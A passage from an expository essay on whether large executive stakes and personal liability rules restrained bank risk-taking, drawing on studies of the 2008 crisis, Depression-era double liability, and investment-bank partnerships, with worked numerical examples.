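(1 − *p*) ln(1 + *fg*) + *p* ln(1 − *f*),

and the best choice is

*f* = 1 − *p* − *p*/*g*.

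If the shares return 15% more than a safe investment in every year without a collapse, the answers are:

| Chance of collapse each year, as the executive sees it | Share of wealth to keep in the bank |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 4% | 69% |
| 8% | 39% |
| 13% | Almost none |

Fuld had roughly two thirds of his Lehman money still in the firm at the end of 2006. In this model, that is a sensible choice for someone who puts the chance of collapse at about 4% a year, or about one in three over a decade. A more cautious executive, with a relative risk aversion of 3, would keep so much only if they put the yearly chance at about 0.4%. Keeping a large stake is therefore good evidence that an executive did not think collapse was likely, but much weaker evidence that they saw no danger, since a yearly risk that a well-paid owner would tolerate may alarm everyone else.

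Even if an executive sincerely misjudged the danger, incentives may have contributed to the mistake.

### Reasons not to look

A bank chief can be worse off for learning of a serious danger. Once a stress test shows one, the board may insist on shrinking a profitable business, a regulator may step in, and selling shares before the news is public may become illegal. These consequences are missing from the simplest theory of decisions, in which free information never hurts because a person can always ignore it.

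In an invented example, a bank is expanding into a new kind of lending, and its chief executive will earn an extra $10 million in bonuses if the expansion continues. There is a 20% chance that the loans are dangerous. The bank has a 20% chance of collapse if they are dangerous and a 1% chance if they are sound. Collapse would cost the executive $40 million in shares. A test would reveal whether the loans are dangerous, and the board would stop the expansion if they were.

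| | No test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of collapse | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Executive's average gain | $8.1 million | $7.7 million |

The test would cut the risk of collapse by five sixths, but the executive is $400,000 better off without it. The executive can neglect the test just by treating other work as more urgent, without lying or planning to ruin the bank.

A larger stake can reverse this. If the executive has $100 million in shares at risk and believes there is a 20% chance of finding something wrong, the expected gain from having the test done is $2 million. If he or she believes the chance is only 2%, the expected gain falls to $200,000, and delaying the expansion by a few weeks might cost more than that. Overconfidence therefore weakens the incentive to look carefully that a large stake is supposed to create.

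Motives can also change what people sincerely believe. Cheng and colleagues cite a theory by the economist Roland Bénabou in which wishful thinking spreads through a firm until its members are collectively blind to bad news. They stress that their tests cannot establish why the securitization managers were unaware of the bubble, and that badly designed pay is a possible cause. The poor results of managers at issuing firms fit this explanation, since their income depended most directly on selling mortgage securities. The results would fit equally well if optimists about housing were drawn to that work. In either case, people who believe what their job rewards them for believing will invest their own money accordingly, so their losses do not show that the job's incentives were harmless.

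## Whether large stakes caused the risk or only accompanied it

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's regressions link larger dollar stakes with worse results in the crisis, but the stakes were not randomly assigned. The boards, investors and executives who decided how many shares a chief executive held also influenced how much risk the bank took. Large stakes and high risk could therefore occur together even if neither affected the other.

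Suppose that half of all banks are bold and have a 25% chance of failing in a crisis, while the other half are careful and have a 5% chance. Chief executives hold large stakes at 70% of the bold banks and 30% of the careful ones. A researcher who can't tell bold banks from careful ones would see this:

| True effect of a large stake | Failure rate with large stakes | Failure rate with small stakes |
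|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 11% |
| Cuts the chance of failure by a fifth | 15.2% | 11% |

If executives tend to hold larger stakes at banks that are more willing to take risks, large stakes can appear to increase risk even if they make every bank that has them safer. Controlling for a bank's size, debt and past returns solves this problem only to the extent that those figures reflect the bank's willingness to take risks.

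### Three other explanations

**Risky firms may have to pay more to attract managers.** In the model of pay from the first section, a manager who owns a fraction *b* of a firm and dislikes risk will take the job only if expected pay covers three things: what he or she could get elsewhere, the burden of the work, and

½ *r b²σ²*,

the cost of bearing the risk in the stake. Take a manager with $20 million of wealth, a relative risk aversion of 2 and a $10 million stake. If the share price has a volatility of 20% a year, bearing the risk costs the manager the equivalent of about $200,000 a year. At a volatility of 40% it costs $800,000, so the riskier firm has to pay $600,000 more for the same person with the same stake. If it pays partly in shares, and the manager keeps them, the stake grows as well.

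Investors who want risk may choose both a bank's strategy and its executives' pay. They buy into an aggressive bank, support directors who favor growth, and approve pay that rewards it. Executives' large stakes might then be one way these investors get the risk they want, or the stakes might make no difference because the investors would have got the same strategy without them.

Managers who tolerate risk may accept and keep large stakes. A risk-averse executive would avoid Bear Stearns, or would join and sell shares at every opportunity. Two studies that Cheng and colleagues cite fit this account. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Puri, risk-averse chief executives were more likely to receive their pay as salary, and Becker found that wealthier chief executives in Sweden had stronger incentives. Becker's result also suggests that a stake that looks huge may belong to someone who can afford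 to lose it.

Different observations would support each account:

| Explanation | What one would hope to observe |
|---|---|
| Large stakes cause risk | An outside event changes the stakes, and risk follows, although the managers and investors stay the same |
| Risky firms pay more | The risk comes before the high pay, and the pay stays high under new managers |
| Investors choose both | Risk and pay change together after the bank's shareholders change |
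| Managers sort themselves | Risk-taking and large stakes follow a person from one bank to the next |

More than one account could be true. A risky bank might attract a bold manager, whose stake then encourages even more risk.

### Firms that had been risky for years

In *Yesterday's Heroes*, Cheng, Harrison Hong and José Scheinkman tested the idea that risk leads to high pay. They used data on 349 American banks, securities dealers and insurers from 1992 to 2008.

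Large firms pay their executives more, so the researchers first estimated the pay expected for each firm's size and type. They averaged the yearly pay of each firm's top five executives, including grants of shares and options, and compared it with pay at firms of the same type and market value. Pay was about 40% higher at firms with twice the market value. A firm's "residual" pay was the amount above or below the prediction. A firm one standard deviation above the prediction paid nearly twice the predicted amount.

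Many of the firms that later collapsed had high residual pay. On a scale from 1 for the lowest-paying fifth of firms to 5 for the highest, Bear Stearns and Countrywide both averaged 4.9, AIG 4.4 and Lehman 4.3, while JPMorgan averaged 2.2. But the match is far from perfect, since Goldman Sachs survived with a score of 4.1, the same as Merrill Lynch's, and Washington Mutual failed with a lower score than Wells Fargo's.

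These differences in pay lasted. The correlation between a firm's residual pay in one year and the next was 0.70, and firms largely kept their ranking when their chief executive changed. Differences in risk also lasted. The main measure of risk was beta, which is how much a firm's share price tends to move when the whole stock market moves by 1%. A firm with a beta one standard deviation higher had residual pay 0.27 standard deviations higher the next year, or about 18% more pay. The link was almost as strong when Cheng and colleagues used each firm's beta from the year it first listed its shares, typically in the 1980s, and pay in the 2000s cannot have caused that earlier risk.

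The timing is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that boards introduced lavish pay and recklessness followed. But a firm's pay practices may be as old as its risk-taking. If Bear Stearns had rewarded risk-taking since it went public, its early risk would predict its later pay even though pay had been causing the risk all along. Measuring risk further back in time does not rule this out.

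Cheng and colleagues also found that firms with high residual pay in 1992–94 tended to earn better returns for shareholders than similar firms from 1995 to 2000, when the stock market boomed. Firms with high residual pay in 1998–2000 tended to have worse returns from 2001 through the crash. Once the researchers controlled for beta, pay no longer predicted returns. High-paying firms seem to have made larger bets on the market, which raised their returns when it rose and lowered them when it fell. If their managers had mainly been enriching themselves at shareholders' expense, one would expect poor returns in both periods.

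The evidence above concerns yearly pay, but the argument about caution concerns stakes, for which the evidence is weaker in both directions. The percentage of a firm that its top five executives owned had almost no relation to the firm's risk in the previous year, and the same was true of the dollar value of their holdings. This is a problem for the view that large stakes generally cause risk, because riskier firms should then have had larger stakes. It is as much a problem for the view that banks with large stakes had bad results because risky firms gave their executives more shares.

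Theory would lead one to expect smaller stakes at risky firms, because the same percentage exposes a manager to more luck. Cheng and colleagues suggest that risky firms kept stakes up because a manager's effort mattered more there. If an extra unit of effort adds *h* to the firm's value, the best share to give the manager becomes

*b* = 1 / (1 + *rσ²c″*/*h²*),

which stays the same when *h²* rises in step with *σ²*. Riskier firms did earn more profit and revenue for each dollar of assets, as this requires.

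The one exception to the flat pattern is that firms with a higher beta in their first year on the stock market later had somewhat larger insider stakes, by 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation of beta. This fits the idea that large stakes accompany risk, since most of those stakes came after the risk. It would also fit a founder who owned much of the firm from the start and took risks throughout.

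### Investors and the freedom to hold back

Cheng and colleagues found that neither a firm's defenses against takeover nor its share of independent directors was related to pay or risk. These usual measures of shareholder control therefore gave no support to the common criticism that bankers' pay reflected executives whom shareholders could not control. Firms in which pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions owned more of the shares paid more and took more risk. One standard deviation more institutional ownership went with residual pay 0.29 standard deviations higher and beta 0.22 higher. As an example of such an investor, they cite Bill Miller, a well-known fund manager at Legg Mason, who held large positions in firms such as Bear Stearns.

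Cheng and colleagues infer that some investors understood these firms were risky and wanted them that way. Tuck School of Business' *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, an article from Cheng's university, describes the bosses in this account as well-paid servants of the shareholders. The abstract of a draft by Cheng and colleagues goes further than the published paper, suggesting that investors with different tastes push firms toward different levels of risk. The published model takes each firm's risk as given, so it cannot show who chose it. Institutions may have bought shares in firms that were already aggressive, without influencing their strategy. Telling these explanations apart would require a change in a bank's shareholders that was unrelated to its strategy.

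If investors did want risk, a cautious chief executive could be dismissed, and owning more shares would not solve that problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the boom ends, and a board will tolerate two years of falling behind rivals before it replaces a cautious chief executive with someone bolder. The cautious executive then has a 36% chance of being proved right in time. Otherwise the successor takes the risks, and any shares the departed executive still owns are exposed to them. The median bank chief executive in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample had the equivalent of about 1% of the bank, which was worth a great deal of money but gave them far too few votes to prevent a dismissal.

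A large stake could add to the pressure to take risks. If a bank's shares fall 10% because it turned away business, an executive who holds $100 million of them immediately loses $10 million on paper, while the benefit of caution may be years away. Careful banks visibly fell behind in 2006, when the large banks that later did worst in Beltratti and Stulz's sample far outperformed those that later did best.

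Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, made the best-known statement of this pressure in July 2007. "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance," he told the *Financial Times*, adding that Citigroup was still dancing. Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince Confirms That Risky Behavior Drives Out Prudent* (2010) took this as an admission that risky banks beat prudent ones while markets reward risk.

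Prince's remark seems less like an admission in context. Time reported that day that he was answering a question about loans to private-equity firms, which borrow heavily to buy companies, and not about mortgages. He expected the lending boom to end at some point and said things would then be "complicated," but he thought so much money was available that the trouble in subprime mortgages would not disrupt the boom. Time considered his position rational, since no bank could know when the boom would end and one that pulled back early might give up years of fees. The blogger Yves Smith replied that every bank was planning to pull back late, so Prince was probably underestimating how quickly conditions could change.

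Prince had reason to worry about falling behind. Some investors were already criticizing him because Citigroup's shares had lagged those of its Wall Street rivals, according to The Financial Express' *Citigroup warns of 60pc drop in earnings*. Other banks financed buyouts too. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, one of the lower-paying firms in *Yesterday's Heroes*, said his bank was also stuck with a couple of buyout loans, International Business Times reported.

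Prince left in November 2007, after Citigroup announced write-downs of $8 billion to $11 billion. Mother Jones' *Citi's Fallen Gurus Repent* reports that in 2010 he told the official inquiry he was sorry his management had not foreseen what was coming. Taken together, his statements suggest that he felt he had to keep lending and also thought it was safe enough to do so. One executive's words can't establish whether the pressure or the belief mattered more, and an executive who wanted to lend would naturally say the market required it.

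### Whose shares counted at smaller banks

Most of the evidence so far comes from large, publicly traded firms. *The Roles of Corporate Governance in Bank Failures* (Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch, 2016) compared 85 American commercial banks that failed between 2007 and 2010 with 256 that survived. The failed banks averaged about $1 billion in assets, a small fraction of what the typical firm in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample had. Unlike the other studies, the paper counted the shares of four groups of insiders separately.

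| Insiders | Average stake at surviving banks | Average stake at failed banks | Relation to failure, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 1.4% | 2.9% | None |
| Other chief officers, such as finance chiefs | 0.5% | 2.6% | Larger stakes, more failures |
| Lower-level managers, mostly vice presidents | 2.9% | 16.1% | Larger stakes, more failures |
| Outside directors | 7.6% | 16.6% | Larger stakes, fewer failures, but only in the year before |

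Berger and colleagues controlled for capital, bad loans, reliance on construction lending and local house prices, all measured one year before failure, two years before, and at the end of 2006. The results for other chief officers and lower-level managers held at all three dates. By their estimates, if lower-level managers owned 10 percentage points more of a bank, its odds of failing a year later were about a third higher.

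One explanation is that all insiders with shares have a reason to gamble, because deposit insurance covers part of the loss, but a chief executive also has a public reputation to lose. A vice president can find another job more easily. Banks had more bad loans where chief officers other than the chief executive owned more shares, and their income from activities other than lending was more prone to extreme results where lower-level managers owned more.

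The figures on lower-level managers hint at a different interpretation. At the failed banks, their average stake was 16%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. A spread that wide is possible only if vice presidents owned most of the shares at some banks and very little at most others. Vice presidents who own most of a bank are more like controlling shareholders than employees who receive stock bonuses. If such banks account for the result, it adds to the evidence on powerful owners but shows little about the effects of giving shares to staff.

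The results that best support the belief that ownership makes people careful come from splitting the sample. Ten percentage points more ownership by the chief executive was associated with about 44% lower odds of failure two years later among the smallest quarter of the banks, and about 59% lower odds among banks without publicly traded securities. The same pattern appeared in data from the end of 2006 but not in data from the year before failure. At larger and listed banks, the chief executive's stake made no significant difference.

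This may be evidence against the claim that ownership never restrains bankers, but it is weak. The results are significant only at the 10% level, small banks are often also unlisted, and the regressions contain fewer than 50 failures. The result for outside directors is even weaker. Directors who see a failure coming may sell their shares, which would leave smaller stakes at banks that later failed even if ownership had restrained nobody.

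Berger and colleagues' sample also overrepresents failed banks, because they had ownership data for 34% of the eligible failed banks but only 6% of the survivors. A statistical correction for this left their main results unchanged. However, the results for chief officers changed as the study developed. A 2012 draft by Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch put chief executives and other chief officers in one group. In that draft, larger stakes for this group and for outside directors were associated with substantially fewer failures. In a December 2012 draft by Berger and colleagues, neither group's stakes had a direct effect. Only the published version separates chief executives, whose stakes showed no effect, from other chief officers, whose larger stakes were associated with more failures.

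Even so, one would expect a stake to restrain risk-taking at small banks in particular. Shares in an unlisted bank are hard to sell, so an executive cannot easily cash out before a disaster. A local owner-manager is more likely to have most of a fortune in the bank, and an owner with enough votes need not fear dismissal for turning business away. The danger was also easier to see, because a half-built housing estate is simpler to judge than a security made from pieces of thousands of mortgages. Construction and development loans made up 26% of assets at the failed banks and 7% at the survivors, and loan losses alone caused 41 of the 85 failures.

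Sullivan and Spong (2007), an older study summarized by Berger and colleagues, supports this reading and comes closest to testing the size premise. It examined American banks in 1991–94. Banks run by their owners were less risky when more of the owner-manager's wealth was in the bank. When hired managers owned more shares, their banks were riskier, although monitoring by the owners could reduce the effect.

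### What a comparison of banks can establish

Comparing banks at one moment cannot show what would have happened to Lehman if Fuld had owned half as much of it, but it can make some claims hard to believe. If large stakes had halved a bank's chance of failure, and banks with large and small stakes still failed equally often, then the banks with large stakes would have had to be twice as dangerous to begin with. *Yesterday's Heroes* found almost no relation between insiders' stakes and earlier risk, so a hidden difference that big seems unlikely, at least if share prices reflected risk fairly well. The comparison could easily have missed a modest effect, whether large stakes reduced risk or increased it.

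A result from one period may also not hold in another. According to Berger and colleagues, Gorton and Rosen (1995) found that managers' shareholding was associated with more risk when the banking industry was in distress, and that the relation could reverse when the industry was healthy.

An experiment that randomly gave large stakes to some chief executives and small ones to others would settle whether large stakes caused the risk. No study of the 2008 crisis did this, and it is hard to see how one could have. Boards negotiate their chief executives' pay and would not let a researcher set it at random. Most of a large stake also builds up over decades, through old grants, a rising share price and the executive's decisions not to sell. An executive assigned an unwelcome stake could decline the job or sell the shares.

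There were too few large banks to test by experiment whether large stakes caused the risk. An experiment would need about 680 banks in each group to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 15% to 10%, and Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú's whole sample had 129 firms. The nearest substitute is an event that changed bankers' incentives and that neither the bankers nor their boards chose, such as a change in the law on what owners and executives must pay when a bank fails.

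## Personal liability beyond the value of the shares

Legislatures have several times changed what a bank's owners must pay when it fails, and some of these changes put the owners' wealth outside the bank at risk. Researchers have used the changes to test whether fear of loss restrains bankers.

### What each rule could take from one banker

Under limited liability, which banking historians call single liability, the shareholders of a failed bank lose their shares and owe nothing more. Under double liability, they also owe up to the par value of their shares, which is the amount the first buyers paid in. Under unlimited liability, the owners owe whatever the bank cannot pay. They may each owe a part of that debt in proportion to their holdings, or they may be jointly and severally liable, so that creditors can collect all of it from any one of them.

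According to *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021), double liability was the usual rule for American banks from the nineteenth century until 1933. Unlike pay in shares, the rule was a safety measure from the start. Senator Sherman, who helped design the national banking system of 1864, said its purpose was to keep shareholders and directors out of "hazardous operations."

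Suppose a banker in 1873 owns a fifth of a bank whose shareholders have paid in $500,000. His household has $300,000 in all: $100,000 of bank shares, $40,000 of other property in his name, and $160,000 that his wife inherited. The bank fails and is $600,000 short of what it owes. The household would lose:

| Rule | If creditors can take the wife's property | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |
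| Double liability | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Unlimited, in proportion to shares | $220,000 | $140,000 |
| Unlimited, joint and several | $300,000 | $140,000 |

When the wife's inheritance is safe, the three harsher rules all cost the banker the same amount, because he has nothing else to give. Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they cannot pay for the harm they may cause, and making such people liable for still more does not deter them any further.

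Extra liability differs from a larger stake in one important way. More shares give an executive more to gain from a gamble as well as more to lose, whereas liability adds only to the loss. Take again the bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95, and suppose its shareholders paid in 5. They could refuse all gambles and keep their 5. They could accept the coin toss that leaves the assets at 110 or 85. Or they could accept the bet with a 98% chance of raising the assets to 101 and a 2% chance of cutting them to 40. On average, the shareholders would end up with:

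| Rule | Refuse | Coin toss | Small chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | 5 | 7.5 | 5.88 |
| Double liability | 5 | 5 | 5.78 |
| Unlimited, if the owners can pay | 5 | 2.5 | 4.78 |

Double liability removes the whole profit from the coin toss. An executive with logarithmic utility would take the toss under limited liability if most of his or her wealth were outside the bank, but refuses it under double liability at any level of wealth. Double liability barely changes the value of the second bet, since the disaster costs 60 and the shareholders bear only 10 of it. Unlimited liability makes the second bet a bad one only for owners who can pay. A risk-neutral sole owner would still gain on average if he or she had less than 44 outside the bank, a threshold almost nine times the stake.

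### New England bankers and their wives' property

Under the common law, a husband gained ownership or control of most of his wife's property when they married, and his creditors could often take it. During the nineteenth century, American states passed laws that kept a wife's property separate. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses these laws to study bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880.

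The laws limited a bank manager's liability only if he married after his state passed one. If he had married earlier, his wife's wealth was still at risk. In the example above, marrying after the law would reduce the household's loss under double liability from $200,000 to $140,000, although the banker's stake in the bank would be the same.

Koudijs and colleagues found that banks had higher leverage and made more risky and fraudulent loans if their managers had married after a law reduced the personal liability of newly married bankers. These banks were also slower to recognize losses, and they lost more capital and deposits than other banks in the long depression of 1873–78. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

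This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the question, because legislators were changing marriage law and had no reason to tailor the change to how reckless a particular bank was. But managers did not marry at random times. Those who married after a law passed were probably younger on average, and inexperienced managers might have lent badly under any rule. Inexperience does not easily explain why the effects grew with the amount of liability removed, although managers who married into rich families may have differed from those who didn't.

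Bankers with less to lose made riskier loans and were slower to admit that loans had gone bad, which suggests that personal exposure affects how honestly a banker assesses the books. Because the study concerns managers, it is more relevant to executives than research on shareholders in general.

### Double liability in the Great Depression

By the late 1920s, most states imposed double liability on the banks they chartered, but a few did not. Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks with and without it. They paired each of six states with limited liability (Alabama, Connecticut, Missouri, New Jersey, Tennessee and Virginia) with a neighbor that had double liability. They chose paired areas within the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks responded to the crisis differently. National banks, which had double liability everywhere, had also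 failed at similar rates in the paired areas. Within each pair, the researchers kept only banks of comparable size.

A bank counted as distressed if, between 1929 and February 1933, it closed, sold itself to another bank or had to replace lost capital. Just under 29% of the banks with double liability were distressed, compared with 37% of those with limited liability.

| Form of distress | Difference at banks with limited liability, in percentage points | Relative difference |
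|---|---|---|
| Any | +8.4 | +29% |
| Takeover by another bank | +5.9 | +69% |
| Permanent closure | +3.1 | +20% |
| Emergency sale of new shares | +0.7 | +33% |
| Temporary closure | −0.9 | −27% |

The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and distress was more common under limited liability in all eight pairs of areas. Takeovers account for most of it. Most of these takeovers were probably rescues, because in 84% of those with usable records, the two banks wrote down capital when they combined. The evidence would be weaker if they had been mergers between healthy banks.

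With only twelve states, it is hard to rule out other differences between them as explanations. Using national banks to control for local conditions raised the estimate to 10 points but made it less precise (p = 0.105). Controlling for every measured difference in state banking regulation at once cut the estimate to 6.3 points. The results were similar for banks outside the Federal Reserve System. They were also similar for banks too small to qualify for a national charter, which could not easily have switched charters to get the liability rule they wanted.

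Modern regulators usually try to make banks safer by requiring more capital, which absorbs losses before a bank fails. Under double liability, shareholders pay only after the failure, so it could have prevented failures only by changing how people behaved. It may have discouraged runs, since depositors had less to fear when shareholders were liable for the bank's debts. But according to the causes that the Federal Reserve recorded, bad loans contributed much more than runs to the extra closures.

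The banks with limited liability had not looked riskier in advance, since in 1928 the two groups had similar leverage and similar amounts of cash. Aldunate and colleagues infer that the difference lay in risks outsiders could not see, either worse loans before 1929 or bigger gambles once losses began. They cannot say how far managers, as opposed to other shareholders, were responsible. But bank managers and directors of the time typically owned many shares, so extra liability greatly increased what they could lose.

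### Earlier studies and some contrary results

Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, studied 84 listed state banks in California, Illinois and Missouri from 1900 to 1915. Banks under stricter liability had steadier share prices and fewer risky assets. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their net worth fell. That last result is the most telling, because limited liability gives owners the strongest reason to gamble when a bank is close to failure. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I*, which covers 1878 to 1912, likewise found that banks whose shareholders owed more in a failure appear to have taken less risk.

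In *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, Grossman (2001) concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. In his state totals for 1892–1930, states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, especially in 1930. State totals also reflect other differences among states' banks, including how many were small and rural, and those banks failed most often in the Depression. The comparison of similar banks in neighboring states is therefore better evidence, but it does not resolve the conflict with Grossman's results for crises.

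Aldunate and colleagues also cite a study by Calomiris and Wilson of about 40 listed banks in New York City, which found that limited liability was associated with *less* volatile assets between 1929 and 1933. Depositors may explain this, because they have less reason to watch a bank whose shareholders have promised to cover part of a loss. A bank without that promise may have to stay safer to keep its deposits. This effect works against the restraint that liability places on owners, and the balance could differ between a New York bank with well-informed depositors and a country bank in Missouri. Deposit insurance has since given depositors less reason to watch banks, so the restraint on owners might matter more today.

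### From partnerships to public companies

Most Wall Street investment banks were once partnerships with unlimited liability, so the partners who ran them could lose everything they owned if the firm couldn't pay its debts. According to a popular account of the 2008 crisis, the firms became reckless when they gave up this arrangement and sold shares to the public. People predicted this at the time. When Bear Stearns announced its share sale in 1985, an analyst told *The New York Times* that partnerships were more prudent because "they are putting their own money where their mouths are."

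Diao, Golubov and Pandes (2026), in *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms’ Access to Capital*, date the changes:

| Firm | End of partners' unlimited liability | New form | Years until 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | October 1970 | Private corporation | 38 |
| Bear Stearns | October 1985 | Public corporation | 23 |
| Goldman Sachs | November 1996 | Limited liability partnership | 12 |

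These dates do not fit the popular account well. Lehman's partners gave up unlimited liability almost four decades before the firm failed, while Goldman, the last firm to do so, survived. Some firms also gave up unlimited liability and went public at different times. Goldman did not sell shares to the public until 1999.

Unlimited liability had not prevented heavy losses at the partnerships either. Goldman lost heavily on bond trading in 1994, when its managing partners' personal wealth was still at risk. Several partners then withdrew their capital, and the firm changed its legal form largely in response. Partners who fear losing their own wealth may run a firm more carefully, but they may also withdraw their capital when the firm most needs it.

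Diao and colleagues tested whether investment banks took more risk after giving up unlimited liability, but only in underwriting. In a typical share offering, the bank buys the new shares from the company at a fixed price and resells them to investors, so it loses money if the shares turn out to be worth less than it paid. The researchers found 16 banks that gave up unlimited liability between 1970 and 2006 and had enough data to study six, including Goldman and Bear Stearns but not Lehman. They compared each bank's clients in the four years before the change and the four years from the change onward with the clients of similarly ranked banks whose legal form had stayed the same.

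After the change, the banks took on riskier clients:

| Clients | Change relative to similar banks | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly listed companies less than eight years old | +13 percentage points | 45.5% |
| Newly listed companies in technology | +11 points | About 50% |
| Daily share-price volatility after listing | +0.7 points | 3.8% |
| Credit rating of companies issuing bonds | About one notch lower | |

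The gaps appeared only after the change in liability. The researchers found no similar shift toward risky clients at banks that went from private to public corporations, where the bankers had limited liability both before and after. So, at least in underwriting, the loss of personal liability seems to have mattered more than the stock market listing, though the popular account doesn't separate the two.

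Goldman accounts for 179 of the 296 share listings handled by the banks that changed form. The four years after its change, 1996 to 1999, were the height of the internet boom. Similar banks faced the same boom, but Goldman may have been better placed to win technology clients. Without Goldman, several results lost statistical significance, though the shift toward technology companies and toward less profitable companies selling additional shares remained. Diao and colleagues do not claim that the new legal form caused the shift, since a bank planning riskier business might have sought limited liability first.

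Taking on riskier clients also did not mean that the banks were reckless. The new clients were no more likely than earlier ones to do badly over the following five years, and there was no sign that the banks checked them less carefully. The study makes it more plausible that partners would have avoided some of the risks of 2006. It is not evidence that they would have avoided the leverage and mortgage trading that brought down Bear Stearns and Lehman, because it did not examine either.

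Unlimited liability has one clear advantage over a large shareholding, which is that executives cannot protect themselves by cashing out. Limited liability kept the money that Fuld had taken out of Lehman safe from the firm's creditors. If he had been a general partner, they could have claimed whatever was left of it.

### Failures, hidden wealth and lost lending

Extra liability didn't prevent the banking collapse of the 1930s. More than a third of the commercial banks open in 1929 disappeared during the Depression, though most American banks had double liability. If the estimate from neighboring states is right, double liability prevented a little more than a fifth of the distress that would have occurred under limited liability. That is a large effect for a single rule, but most of the distress would still occur. Owners who fear for their own money can still misjudge a loan, and a careful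 bank can still fail when all its borrowers are in trouble at once.

Many of the shareholders who had to pay under double liability in the 1930s had no part in running the banks and were already in financial difficulty. Their resentment helped to end the rule soon after 1933, when federal deposit insurance seemed to make it unnecessary. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* proposes a return to extended liability to shift more of the risk of extreme losses from deposit insurers to shareholders. A rule based on par value would do little today, because shares often have a par value of a dollar or a cent.

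Owners may try to escape liability by selling their shares or giving away their property. Lawmakers anticipated the sales, so someone who sold shares after a bank had got into trouble remained liable. In some states, sellers remained liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay, even if the bank had still been open at the time of the sale. Courts enforced the rule strictly. Some people also feared that the rich would refuse to own bank shares and leave them to people with nothing to lose. Aldunate and colleagues recount that Martin Van Buren, as governor of New York, warned of the "low character" of the shareholders whom double liability might attract. Later research has not supported this fear. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* found that double liability went with more concentrated shareholdings, which would give each large owner more reason to watch the bank.

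Property that the owner has moved to a spouse is harder to reach. In the New England study, bankers behaved differently when the law protected their wives' wealth, so a liability rule that is easy to avoid would probably restrain them less. Insurance can have the same effect. Diao and colleagues note that bankers in a partnership might have bought personal cover, or had clients agree to reimburse them for losses.

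At the largest banks, even perfect enforcement would recover very little. All the bonuses and share proceeds that the top five executives at Bear Stearns received between 2000 and 2008 would have covered a loss of less than 0.4% of the firm's assets. Nearly all of a large bank's possible losses exceed what its executives could pay, so liability can deter them only through the threat of personal ruin. That threat is a strong deterrent for most people, but it is no stronger when the bank's failure would cost others $200 billion than when it would cost them $2 billion.

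Fear of personal liability may also lead bankers to refuse good loans along with bad ones. Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?*, found that banks in states with extra liability borrowed less and made fewer loans for each dollar of capital. The leverage result conflicts with the 1928 comparison of neighboring states, but if it is right, some customers probably went without credit. Outside banking, Koskinen, Nguyen and Pandes (2020) found that after new laws gave investors in Canadian income trusts limited liability, the trusts raised more outside money, invested more and became more profitable, even though investors had thought they were unlikely to be held liable.

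Evidence from Wall Street is more mixed. Diao and colleagues warn that making bankers more liable could restrict funding for small, fast-growing companies. But they also found that the move to limited liability hurt existing clients, whose share prices fell by an average of 0.4% when their bank announced the change. Smaller clients, and those that had relied on the bank to sell shares, later cut their investment by about 12% to 14%. Their bankers may have shifted their attention to riskier companies that paid better.

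Any lending that liability discourages must also be weighed against the lending that stops when banks get into trouble. Between 1928 and 1932, assets shrank by about 19% at surviving banks with double liability and by nearly 5 percentage points more at surviving banks with limited liability, although chance could explain the difference.

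## Deferred pay, debt-like pay and clawbacks

A liability rule takes money from bankers after their bank has failed, when they may have little left. After 2008, many reformers preferred to change how banks pay executives in the first place. Their main ideas address different premises:

| Change | How it works | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Longer holding periods | The executive cannot sell shares for years | Reach |
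| Clawbacks | The executive must return pay already received | Reach |
| Debt-like pay | The bank owes the executive money that it may not pay if it fails | Shape |

Deferred pay, debt-like pay and clawbacks do not directly correct executives' mistaken beliefs about risk. They give executives more to lose, and so more reason to look for danger, but executives may still fail to see it.

### Locking up the shares

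Bhagat and Bolton want executives' incentive pay to consist only of shares and options that they cannot sell or exercise until two to four years after leaving the bank. In a letter to regulators, Bhagat (2016) suggested one to three years. He reasoned that managers can make the accounts look better than they are for only a year or two, and that three years is long enough to see at least the medium-term results of their decisions.

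Bhagat and Bolton give an example of a losing strategy with a one-in-six chance of a huge loss each year. An executive who follows it for three years has a 58% chance of leaving before any such loss. If the executive must then hold the shares for three more years, and the successor keeps the strategy, the chance of avoiding the loss falls to 33%. The holding requirement makes much less difference when huge losses are rare. If the yearly chance is 1%, the executive avoids the loss 97% of the time without the requirement and 94% of the time with it.

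Bhagat acknowledges that executives would have too much of their wealth in one company, might run short of cash, and might resign early to sell sooner. He would let them sell a small amount each year. Logue, Thomas and Zhang (2026), in *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers*, point out that most banks could not easily use such a scheme, because only 622 of the 4,348 insured American banks, about 14%, have publicly traded shares.

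Locking up executives' shares has a more basic limitation, because a gamble that benefits shareholders at the lenders' expense does so however long they hold their shares. Bhagat accepts that equity pay becomes less effective as a bank's equity approaches zero, and reports that bank chiefs sold significantly more stock as their banks' capital fell. He therefore also wants banks to fund themselves with much more equity.

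### Making the executive a creditor

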